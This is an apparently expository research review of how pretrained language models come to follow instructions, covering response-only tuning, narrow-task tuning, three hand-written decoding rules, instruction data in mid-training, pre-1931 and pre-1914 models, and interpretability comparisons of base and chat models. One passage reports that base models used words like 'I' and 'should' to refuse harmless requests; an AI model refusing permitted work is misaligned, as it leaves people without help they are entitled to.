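Suppose the instruction asks for a tiramisu recipe. To use invented numbers, a base model might give the right recipe a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, a paragraph about tax returns 10⁻⁶⁰, and another request, "Give me a recipe for cake", 10⁻⁵. The model passes the test because the recipe is more probable than the tax paragraph, but it is far more likely to write the other request than the recipe. Response tuning makes answers in general more probable. If it multiplies the probabilities of the recipe and the tax paragraph by 10³⁶, the recipe rises to 10⁻⁴ and becomes more probable than the other request, while the tax paragraph reaches only 10⁻²⁴.

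The test is rather easy, though. Ordinary documents usually stay on one subject, so a model could prefer the recipe just because it mentions mascarpone. On the other hand, the formula uses the probability of a whole response, which tends to be lower for longer responses, so some failures may have occurred because a long correct answer scored lower than a short irrelevant one. The results show that base models connect requests with relevant answers about as well as tuned models do, but they don't show that base models register every detail of a request.

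An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, found evidence that pairs help mainly with details. They ran a similar experiment with four base models and the answers from three datasets. Human evaluators accepted 84% of the answers from Gemma-2-2B and 90% from the larger Gemma-2-9B when the models were response-tuned, meaning trained only on answers. GPT-4 then compared these models with the same models trained on full pairs, and preferred the response-tuned version in 37.6% of comparisons for the 2B model and 40.0% for the 9B model.

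On a test that splits each request into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of them after training on instruction–response pairs and 69% after training on responses alone (response tuning). One request was for five physics questions, each followed by keywords in brackets and separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model wrote suitable questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas. When asked for common interview topics, the model trained on pairs wrote a numbered list and the response-tuned model wrote a paragraph, a small difference that matters for brainstorming.

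An and colleagues also added 100 to 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary answers, leaving out the unsafe requests that had prompted the refusals. The models learned to refuse unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on pairs, although they needed more examples. Each refusal explained the safety rule behind it, which gave a strong clue about the kind of request it answered. But the model still had to recognise such requests, which it must have learned to do in pretraining.

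### Training on one narrow task

Response tuning still shows a model a wide range of good answers. Hewitt and colleagues next trained models on pairs from a single narrow task, where the answers are the wrong kind of text for almost any other request. In the poetry data, for example, each instruction is a request for a poem with a given title, and the response is the poem. In the recipe data, the instruction is the name of a dish, and the response is its ingredients and method. The researchers again compared each model head to head with the same base model tuned on all of LIMA.

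| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems mostly wrote ordinary answers to requests that had nothing to do with poetry. When asked how the US states got their names, the recipe model started with a hyphen, as its recipes did, but then listed states with an explanation for each. One explanation was "Named after the Connecticut River", which it can hardly have learned from a thousand recipes. The mathematics model used the notation of its training data for problems that closely resembled that data. On most other requests, the only trace of the training data was four hash signs and a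 number at the end, which is how that data marks a final answer.

The chess model was the exception, responding to nearly everything with a game, including the question about the states. Hewitt and colleagues suspect the cause is that chess games begin in so few ways. If almost every training example starts with one of a handful of moves, the model can learn to produce those moves whatever the prompt contains. The chess prompts also contained only the two players' ratings, with no request in words, so little in the data connected the model's output with an instruction. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

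Hewitt and colleagues therefore warn that a base model trained only to write code may well answer questions on any subject, even if the company that trained it assumes it won't. They advise testing such a model for safety as though it were a general chatbot.

### Three hand-written rules

If such different training data can all produce instruction following, the necessary change to the base model may be quite simple. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues wrote the change by hand. Their rules give each token a score at every step:

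- The token that ends the answer starts at 0 and gains 0.06 with each token written, so that long answers become less likely.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score. It is strongly negative for "I", "should" and the angle brackets used in the markers, and +1 for exclamation marks, line breaks and the symbols that make headings and lists.
- Any token that has already appeared gets −1.5.

The standard softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. A token with a score of −1.5 is therefore about 0.22 times as probable as one with a score of 0. After 100 tokens, the ending token's score is 6, so it is about 400 times as probable as a token with a score of 0.

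The final model multiplies this distribution by the base model's and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where w is the next token, x is the text so far and Z(x) is the sum of the products over all tokens. Suppose the instruction asks for a tiramisu recipe and only three tokens are possible. The base probabilities are invented, but the scores are the ones Hewitt and colleagues used.

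| Next token | Base probability | Score | Rule probability | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.60 | −5 | 0.0066 | 0.0039 | 0.037 |
| "<" | 0.30 | −4 | 0.0179 | 0.0054 | 0.050 |
| "Mix" | 0.10 | 0 | 0.9756 | 0.0976 | 0.913 |

The base model would probably have begun with "I", perhaps to say that it couldn't help, or with an angle bracket that starts another marker. After the two distributions are multiplied, "Mix" is by far the most probable token. The rules contain nothing about tiramisu and only make some bad openings less likely, so the recipe has to come from the base model. A token also needs reasonable probability under both distributions, so the rules cannot easily force in a word to which the base model assigns very low probability.

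With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the best model trained on one task. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the rule for ending, 14.3% without the rule against repetition and 16.3% without the fixed scores. The answers were coherent but often poor. Hewitt and colleagues print three, of which only an explanation of kickball is really good. The answer about state names drifts into a general history of the country.

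The method involves no training, but its rules include information that people supplied. The researchers adjusted the rules on a separate set of 56 requests, and they penalised "I" and "should" because they had seen base models use those words to refuse harmless requests. Three rules were enough partly because the researchers had studied the base models' mistakes.

A result from Zhao and colleagues supports the idea that simple corrections can greatly improve a base model's answers. When the software always took the most probable token and penalised repetition, the base model Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 for first answers with no examples in its prompt, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Its answers got much worse when tokens were chosen more randomly, whereas the tuned model scored about the same across all the settings. Tuning therefore helps partly by making good answers probable enough that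 the model still gives them when there is some randomness in the choice of tokens.

Hewitt and colleagues measured all their win rates against the same kind of opponent, so the rates can be compared directly. Llama-2-7B won 24.4% with the rules and 43.3% after response tuning, and would have won 50% if it had matched full tuning. The opponent was only a small model tuned on about a thousand examples, yet none of the substitutes matched it. These base models evidently need little change to follow instructions to a rough standard, since three rules that contain no subject knowledge are enough. Win rates are a weaker guide to how far the models are from being good assistants, because they may partly reflect style.

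## Where did the pretrained model learn to follow instructions?

If three hand-written rules are enough to make Llama-2-7B answer requests, the model must have learned from its pretraining text to connect requests with answers. Some of that text contains requests and answers by chance. For recent models, developers have also deliberately added instruction data to the pretraining text, which makes it harder to interpret experiments on how little tuning a base model needs.

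### Requests and answers in ordinary documents

Pretraining includes a little accidental instruction tuning, because some of the text pairs questions with answers. On a forum page, for example, someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug, and the next post explains how. How-to guides and textbook exercises with solutions have a similar structure. When a model trains on such text, it learns to predict the answer from the question, just as it would from a demonstration. But these examples are mixed with a huge amount of text in which something other than an answer follows a question.

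Developers often choose such sources because they are useful. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), which describes how the company built a small open model, lists the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange among the sources for the first stage of pretraining. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites earlier evidence that examples of tasks within ordinary documents help models perform those tasks.

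Chatbots have added another source. People post their conversations online, and researchers have published large collections of them, so a recent crawl of the web can pick up answers written by tuned models. Filtering may also favour pages that resemble instruction data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that the makers of DCLM-Baseline, a public collection of web pages, used a popular post-training dataset as a reference to decide which pages to keep. DCLM is one of the web sources for SmolLM3. It is hard to know how much chatbot text and filtering matter for most models, because their developers don't publish the pretraining data.

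### Instruction data in mid-training

Many developers end pretraining with a shorter stage on selected data, called mid-training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its data, so outsiders can see what this stage contains. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) introduced a mid-training collection for the institute's OLMo 2 models. A breakdown in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) shows that this collection included 17 billion tokens from an enlarged version of FLAN's data, the research datasets that Wei and colleagues had converted into instructions.

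The next generation went further. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the composition of a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens, grouped here by type.

| Type of text | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific documents | 32.5% |
| Code | 20.0% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Worked reasoning from other models | 8.3% |
| Instruction data | 6.1% |

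The instruction data consists of 5 billion tokens from FLAN and 1.1 billion from Tulu 3. This total, which includes requests as well as answers, is about ten thousand times the length of all the answers in InstructGPT's demonstrations. The question-and-answer data also came from tuned models. For one part of it, the Olmo 3 team had GPT-4o mini rewrite Reddit discussions as multiple-choice questions.

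The team's stated purpose was to prepare the model for post-training. To check the effect, the team trained on an intermediate version of the mix with and without the instruction and reasoning data, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The average score on tests for base models was 50.7 with this data and 48.8 without it, and the largest gain was in mathematics, from 43.1 to 48.7. The comparison doesn't show how much the instruction data helped the model respond to open-ended requests, because it removed both kinds of data at once and the tests covered questions, mathematics and code.

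The team also found a reason to keep chat markers out of mid-training. When the Tulu 3 data contained special tokens for the start and end of a turn, the model kept producing those tokens in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. With the same markers written as ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The team chose to separate messages with plain line breaks, so the Olmo 3 base model was trained on millions of requests with answers, but without the chat format. If someone then tunes it on a thousand examples and it becomes a fluent assistant, those examples may get credit for behaviour the model had already learned in mid-training.

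Hugging Face added instruction and reasoning datasets to the last stage of SmolLM3's pretraining. It then trained the model on four passes through 35 billion tokens of worked reasoning, this time in a chat format. It did what it called supervised fine-tuning only after that, on a dataset of 1.8 billion tokens.

Instruction data can also come from reusing another developer's training mix. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose mid-training reused the Olmo 3 mix and changed only a few science and reasoning subsets, so it included that mix's instruction data.

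### Pretraining on nothing but instructions

Patel and colleagues pretrained models entirely on requests and answers. They collected about 18 million real queries from chat logs, forums and search engines, and turned each into a template by replacing specific details with gaps. For example, a request to compare two particular cameras could become a request to compare any two products. Software matched each web document with templates that could be filled from it, and a small language model filled the gaps and picked out a passage as the answer. At least 80% of each answer had to come directly from the document. A judge model then removed weak pairs. This process produced about 1.08 billion pairs from one collection of documents.

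The researchers trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on equal numbers of tokens, using either the original documents, these pairs or other researchers' synthetic questions. They put every test request after the label "Instruction:" or the equivalent label from the model's training data. MixEval is a set of questions with known answers. The win rates come from comparisons with the model trained on FineInstructions data.

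| Pretraining text | MixEval, 23 billion tokens | MixEval, 300 billion tokens | Win rate, 23 billion | Win rate, 300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 17.8% | 24.0% | 26.4% | 36.4% |
| Other synthetic questions | 19.8% | 27.1% | 31.8% | 23.9% |
| FineInstructions | 31.7% | 33.0% | – | – |

The first row is the most informative about where instruction following comes from. Nobody had added instruction data to those documents or tuned the models afterwards, yet Patel and colleagues found that the models answered most requests well enough for a judge to assess the answers. The labels helped by showing that an answer should come next, and the software always chose the most probable token, a setting that already suited the base model Mistral-7B. Even so, the models had evidently learned from plain web documents to give rough answers.

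The advantage of the FineInstructions models is harder to interpret. All their training data had the exact form of the test, which was new to the other models. Patel and colleagues reply that the rival synthetic data also consisted of questions and answers but helped much less. That is a good argument that format isn't the whole explanation. However, many of the rival questions, such as one asking which club Helen likes, made sense only alongside their source document, so they were poor training for standalone requests. A fairer comparison would tune all the models on the same demonstrations before testing them.

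### Preparation for the test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran that kind of comparison on 56 existing base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later, because around then developers began to report practices such as including instruction data in pretraining, as Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo did. They tested the models on GSM8K and on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

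Newer models might simply have had more computation, so the researchers fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used to pretrain it, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. c marks the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and α measures how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one pretrained with the same computation. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

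They then trained every model on the same examples, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After this training, θ was small and not statistically reliable for either test. Older models had improved greatly, in some cases from the level of guessing, while newer ones had improved little. When the researchers gave this training to only some of the older models, those models outscored the other older models by a margin similar to the original gap.

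Another experiment suggests that the newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions without gaining knowledge. HellaSwag and ARC normally score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer and older models did about equally well. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models did much better. The newer models' advantage on MMLU disappeared when the researchers scored it the way HellaSwag and ARC are normally scored.

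The extra training also changed comparisons between model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked far better than Pythia, an older family whose models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, Qwen 1.5, Pythia and Llama 2 all improved with computation in much the same way. Rankings on GSM8K moved by 7.7 places on average. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend such training as a default step before any benchmark comparison.

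A model's date is only a rough guide to what is in its data, and the study doesn't separate the effect of deliberate instruction data from that of better filtering or chatbot text on the web. It also doesn't show that the older models already had the ability, since 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model a lot. But it gives a strong reason not to treat "base model" as a fixed starting point. Some of the contamination that the Olmo 3 team found in its own data also came from instruction data. The team removed more than 60,000 training examples for the reading test DROP from sources such as FLAN.

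### Older models and earlier checkpoints

To learn what tuning adds, researchers can start from a model that predates the practice of adding instruction data to pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues used the February 2024 version of OLMo-7B for this reason when they trained on answers without requests. According to *OLMo* (2024), the developers turned the model into a chat assistant in a separate step after pretraining. By version 1.7, they had added instruction data to pretraining.

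Even an older model has trained on some instruction-like text, in forums and textbooks. The OLMo developers also tested the model on benchmarks as it trained and used the results when choosing the data mixture. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues count such choices as an indirect form of training on the test task. OLMo-7B is therefore a control for deliberate instruction data, but we can't use it to learn what a model would do if it had never trained on a question with its answer.

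A checkpoint, or saved version, from just before mid-training is a closer control, since it has the same architecture and earlier data as the finished model. Walsh and colleagues released thousands of such checkpoints for OLMo 2. The choice of checkpoint matters. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model had an average mathematics score of 12.7 after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, and *Olmo 3* reports that 50 billion tokens of mid-training, about 1% more text, raised it to 40.4.

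Some of that rise may come from the learning rate rather than the content of the data. Developers lower the learning rate towards zero during mid-training, which can improve a model by itself. The Olmo 3 team controlled for this in its small trials by also training a copy on the same number of tokens of web text alone. A similar pair of models, one with instruction data and one with only web pages, would be the best starting point for a study of how much tuning a base model needs, although both would still have learned from the modern web.

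### Models that have never read the web

Training only on historical text excludes the web. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe pretraining a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Ordinary instruction data would have given the model modern knowledge and manners, so they took their first demonstrations from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar reference works, whose regular layout makes it easy to separate a request from its answer. An entry for seed cake, for example, could become a request for a recipe.

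The researchers then added two more stages that relied on Claude models, which made talkie a less clean test of whether a model needs the modern web to become an assistant. In the first, they generated new requests, such as ones to summarise a document, and had talkie answer them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and the researchers trained talkie on those judgements with direct preference optimisation. On requests kept out of training, the judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In the second, they tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

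Both stages let a modern assistant influence how talkie responds. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that an earlier 7-billion-parameter version responded in lists after the judging stage. The rise to 3.4 may also overstate the improvement, because talkie was trained to score well with the same judge that gave the ratings.

The starting value of 2.0 is the closest we have to a result for the model with historical tuning alone. It suggests that the old reference books had not made talkie a good assistant. But without a rating for the base model, we can't tell whether they had raised its rating most of the way from 1 to 2 or not at all. The project's public page, talkie-lm, has the base model, the final tuned model and a base model trained on web text, but no version from before the judge was used.

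Some later text also got into the corpus. talkie can give details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, and the 7-billion-parameter version could discuss Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. This matters a lot for tests of whether the model can predict the future. For instruction following, it is a less serious problem than Claude's influence, because a history of the 1940s is unlikely to teach a model to answer like a chatbot.

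Even with that help, talkie has limits. In the blog post *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) asked it to generate a pelican on a bicycle in SVG, a code format for drawings. talkie replied that someone had generated such an SVG in 1860, then described the bird's position on the saddle. It could not have learned the format, but it also treated a request for a drawing as a topic to explain. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found that the tuned talkie struggled even with fill-in-the-gap questions but beat GPT-4o at writing passages to suit a historical setting. Levine and colleagues had planned to release a larger model in summer 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest of its kind.

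### A stricter test with text from before 1914

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave modern models less influence over the answers in *A Language Model from 1913*. They pretrained the 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They then tuned it on 1,000 single exchanges and 30 dialogues, following LIMA's design. Software checked that each of the 1,000 answers used only words from a passage in an old document, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Half of the dialogues came from sources such as catechisms and Dickens, and half from debates in the British Parliament.

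They made a second dataset by training the historical model to write a request for a given answer. After filtering, the dataset had 287,860 pairs, again with answers restricted to words from old sources.

One of their tests shows the effect of tuning especially clearly. They asked each model whether it knew about a historical event and, if so, to explain it and give the year. The table covers events from before each model's cutoff. The strict measure requires the right year and some other correct information, and the relaxed measure drops the year requirement.

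| Model | Correct, strict | Correct, relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| talkie, tuned | 34.5% | 53.3% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 3.6% | 20.5% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 6.2% | 20.3% |

Tuning on about a thousand examples more than tripled TypewriterLM's relaxed score. So few examples can hardly have contained the history needed for that, and the much larger dataset, which could have contained more of it, did not raise the score further. Most likely, the base model had already learned about many of these events, and tuning trained it to explain them when asked. talkie improved far more, but its training also included conversations with Claude.

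More detailed instructions were harder to follow. Luo and colleagues used IFEval, which tests requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, and kept the 263 prompts that suited a historical model. Even talkie met only 22.6% of the individual requirements under strict marking. TypewriterLM with 1,030 examples did significantly worse than talkie on all four measures, and the version with the larger dataset on only one. On open-ended requests, TypewriterLM with 1,030 examples won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a smaller historical model tuned on answers that a modern model had written freely.

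This test is cleaner than talkie but still imperfect. Claude Opus wrote the requests for the 1,000 single exchanges, and a language model helped choose the answers. Pretraining also included some later material because the archive dated long-running journals by their first volume, so TypewriterLM had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Still, the words of the single-exchange answers came from the old texts, and training on answers alone accounts for most of the effect of tuning in newer models.

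The evidence from both projects suggests that a model can learn to answer simple requests without modern web text. It may still need instruction-like text, which existed long before the web in catechisms, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. It is still unclear whether web text makes models much better at following instructions. Researchers could test this by tuning talkie and its web-trained counterpart on the same historical demonstrations and comparing them before any modern model judges their answers. They would also need to account for scanning errors in the old texts, which could explain as much of any advantage for the web-trained model as its exposure to forums and chatbots. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on uncorrected scans of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

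## What changes inside the model?

In the experiments so far, researchers judge models by the text they produce. They can also compare the corresponding internal parts of a tuned model and its base model, because the two have the same architecture.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's activation separately. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the activation into a score for every possible next token. Training changes the weights of these parts, which changes the activations.

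To compare a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version, researchers can subtract one model's weights from the other's, or give both the same text and compare their activations. They can also measure how strongly each part of a prompt influences the answer, or break activations down into features, which are patterns that often have a recognisable meaning. These methods describe differences between the models, but to find out whether a difference affects behaviour, researchers have to intervene, for example by copying an activation from one model into the other and checking how the output changes.

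### The influence of the instruction

In an early comparison, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, measured how much each word of a prompt matters to the answer. They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and Vicuna, an instruction-tuned version of it. The influence of prompt token xₙ on answer token yₘ is the probability that yₘ loses when xₙ is missing:

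I(n, m) = p(yₘ | context) − p(yₘ | context without xₙ).

Removing each token separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated the loss from gradients, which give the effect of a very small change in the input. They rescaled the results for each answer token to a maximum of 10 and ignored values of 7 or less. A prompt token's score is the sum of its remaining values divided by the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers. A token with a value of 10 for one answer token scores 1, and a token with a value of 10 for four answer tokens scores about 2.8. Words that matter throughout the answer therefore score high. The table gives normalised averages for the instruction part of the prompts.

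| Source of prompts | LLaMA | Vicuna | Vicuna, instruction not followed | Vicuna, instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 0.94 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.23 |
| LIMA | 1.27 | 1.56 | 1.28 | 1.62 |
| MT-Bench | 1.18 | 1.34 | 0.93 | 1.46 |

Instruction words influenced the answers of Vicuna, the tuned model, more than those of LLaMA, and their influence was greater when Vicuna followed the instruction. But Wu and colleagues measured each model on its own answers. If LLaMA responds to a request by repeating an email from the prompt, the email will influence that answer more than the request does. The scores may partly reflect that Vicuna follows instructions, without explaining how it does so.

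The study also looked at which pairs of words each attention head links. In the first eight layers, 66% of the heads that changed had gained links for a typical instruction verb such as "write" or "classify", compared with 50% for an ordinary verb, the share expected if tuning had no particular effect. The difference was similar in Mistral, at 69% to 53%. In deeper layers, the differences were not statistically reliable.

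Base models already respond to instructions to some extent. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) found that LLaMA's attention changed when an instruction preceded a sentence. This effect faded in LLaMA's deeper layers, which are closer to the output, but grew in those of Alpaca and Vicuna.

Models also seem to use partly different attention heads to infer a task from an instruction than from worked examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) identified the 20 heads that contributed most for each kind of prompt. Only seven heads were on both lists for one Llama model and four for another, and these numbers were the same before and after post-training. A base model given worked examples may therefore produce much the same answer as a tuned model without working in the same way internally.

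*The Rephrase Circuit*, an exploratory blog post, examines how Llama-3.1-8B responds when asked to rephrase the adjectives in "The quick fox jumps over the dog." On average, the tuned model made a synonym such as "swift" about 1,600 times as probable as the original adjective. The base model made the original almost three times as probable as the synonym, which fits the copying that Raheja and colleagues saw in untuned models. One attention head in layer 30 makes the model less likely to repeat a word. It gave "quick" an attention weight of 0.85 in the tuned model and 0.37 in the base model. Copying that head's output from the tuned model into the base model closed about a fifth of the gap between the models, and no other single head closed more than 6%. The base model already had a head for avoiding repetition, and tuning strengthened it. The post tested only one sentence pattern, so the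 result may not hold for rewriting in general.

### Which layers change, and which are worth training

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shadow-FT* that the weights of a base model and its tuned version are usually very similar. Where they differ depends on the model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found that the output matrix of Gemma-2-2B was almost the same before and after tuning. But in Qwen2.5-1.5B, some directions in the matrix that had stood for punctuation and brackets came to stand for words in Turkish, Korean and English. A model can evidently learn to follow instructions with almost no change to this matrix.

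Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared Mistral-7B and four OLMo 2 models with versions tuned only on demonstrations, which excludes RLHF from the comparison. They scored how similarly two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another, with 1 meaning an identical arrangement. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the largest of the four, the score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between the two models' average activations was below 1 in most layers and above 12 at the end.

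The weights showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter model on a further task, the measured change in attention weights was about 0.05 in the early layers and more than 0.10 in the last.

They also tried to predict the next token directly from each layer. With the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy was below 5% for the first 50 layers, then rose to more than 60% on MMLU. They connect this with task ability emerging late. Another explanation is that earlier layers hold useful information in a form that the output matrix cannot decode, since only the last layer normally feeds into it.

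Two further experiments changed the models instead of only measuring them. In the first, the researchers replaced a fifth of a base model's layers with the corresponding layers from the tuned model. For the 13-billion-parameter model, MMLU accuracy fell by 0.001 when they replaced the first fifth, fell by 0.002 when they replaced the last fifth, and rose by 0.003 when they replaced middle layers. Replacing layers is a good way to test their effect, but differences this small could easily be chance. MMLU also mainly tests knowledge, so it is a poor test of the effect of instruction tuning.

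In the second experiment, they trained only some of the layers. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. They kept the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K math problems.

| OLMo 2 model | All layers trained | Best selection | Which layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 28% | 37.5% | Second fifth from the bottom |
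| 13 billion | 27% | 30% | Middle three-fifths |
| 32 billion | 29% | 32% | Second and third fifths |

Zhao and colleagues call the best fifth of the 7-billion-parameter model "upper-middle", but in their notation it is the second from the bottom. Training only the bottom fifth gave 22% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 25% for the largest. Training only the top fifth of the 1-billion-parameter model gave 13.5%, while training all its layers gave 19%. A division into tenths, tested on recognising toxic text, gave 45.0% for the first tenth, 47.7% for the fifth tenth and 38.2% for the last.

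The last layers changed most in ordinary training, but they were a poor choice when only some layers could be trained. How much the best selection of layers improved on the baseline is less certain, for two reasons. Several selections were compared with a single baseline, so the best one could have done well partly by chance. The 32-billion-parameter model also hardly outperformed one less than a quarter of its size, which suggests that neither was trained as well as it could have been. Learning to solve mathematics problems may also depend on different layers than learning to answer requests in general.

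### When similar activations hide a change

Researchers often compare activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This measure can miss important changes. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, where the first is large for almost any text and the second encodes the text's meaning. If training changes the activation from (10, 1) to (10, −1), the similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, although the second number has reversed its sign.

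Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, looked for such changes with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features in a large dictionary. Chopra started with Gemma 3 1B IT, for which Google had published dictionaries, and trained a separate copy on each of four tasks. Three copies had 2,000 training examples, and the one for calling software tools had 50. Chopra kept the dictionaries fixed, and the largest had 262,144 features.

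The table compares the models before and after training on examples they had not seen. The model has 26 layers.

| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
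| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The activations stayed similar while the features diverged, especially in layer 22. The change was also more varied in layer 22, where the leading direction accounted for only 17% to 33% of the variation in how activations moved, depending on the task. In layer 7, it accounted for 68% to 89%.

To identify the features involved, Chopra moved the original activations along the most disruptive directions and recorded which features switched on or off. A language model then sorted the features by their published descriptions. Although neither task involved code, features related to programming made up 40% of those in layer 22 for natural language inference and 25% for mathematics. These percentages come from small counts, four features out of ten and five out of twenty.

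Chopra also concludes that safety training mainly affects early layers, but the evidence for this is weak. Safety training disrupted 30 features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. The method listed the top ten features for each unusual direction, so these totals only mean that there were three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22.

A bigger limitation for our question is that Gemma 3 1B IT was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows what happens when a chat model learns a narrow task. The experiment also passed the altered activations only through the sparse autoencoder, not the rest of the model, so we can't tell whether the disrupted features affected the model's answers. Each feature has a threshold, and a small change near it can switch the feature on or off with little effect on the output.

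### Features that appear after chat training

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the pretrained base model Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. It uses a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for both models. Each feature has a separate direction in each model. If its direction in the base model has almost no length, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

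Earlier researchers had reported many chat-only features, but Minder and colleagues showed that crosscoders can make shared features look chat-only. The usual training penalises long directions, so it can shrink a weak feature's base direction to nothing even though the base model uses that feature. It can also miss a shared concept that the base model represents through a different combination of features. Most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only features in their first crosscoder failed a check for these errors. A second crosscoder, which limited how many features could be active at once, largely avoided both problems.

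Some of the features that remained match behaviours described earlier. They respond to requests to summarise, rephrase or rewrite text, and to requested lengths. Another responds when a user states something false. A model would need to detect this before it could object to a question about the benefits of eating socks.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the features contributed to the difference between the models' predictions. They took the base model's activations in layer 13, added the chat model's version of selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the chat model's own. Adding all the features in the dictionary closed 59% of the gap over full answers and 78% over tokens 2 to 10. For those early tokens, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 highest-ranked features closed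 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half.

About 40% of the chat-only features responded mainly to the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's only at these markers worked about as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features at every token.

This is causal evidence that the features influence a chat model's predictions. The experiment doesn't show that adding them would turn the base model into an assistant, because the second half of the network always came from the chat model. Minder and colleagues also say that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an existing one that has begun to respond to different text, so a feature for rewriting requests might be either.

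### Knowledge, truth and refusal in the base model

Other researchers have looked for mechanisms that survive tuning. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models from the Llama and Mistral families with their tuned versions, including some trained only on demonstrations. To locate knowledge within a model, they gave it a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one about Seattle. They copied activations from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, one layer and token at a time, and recorded where this shifted the model's output from "false" towards "true".

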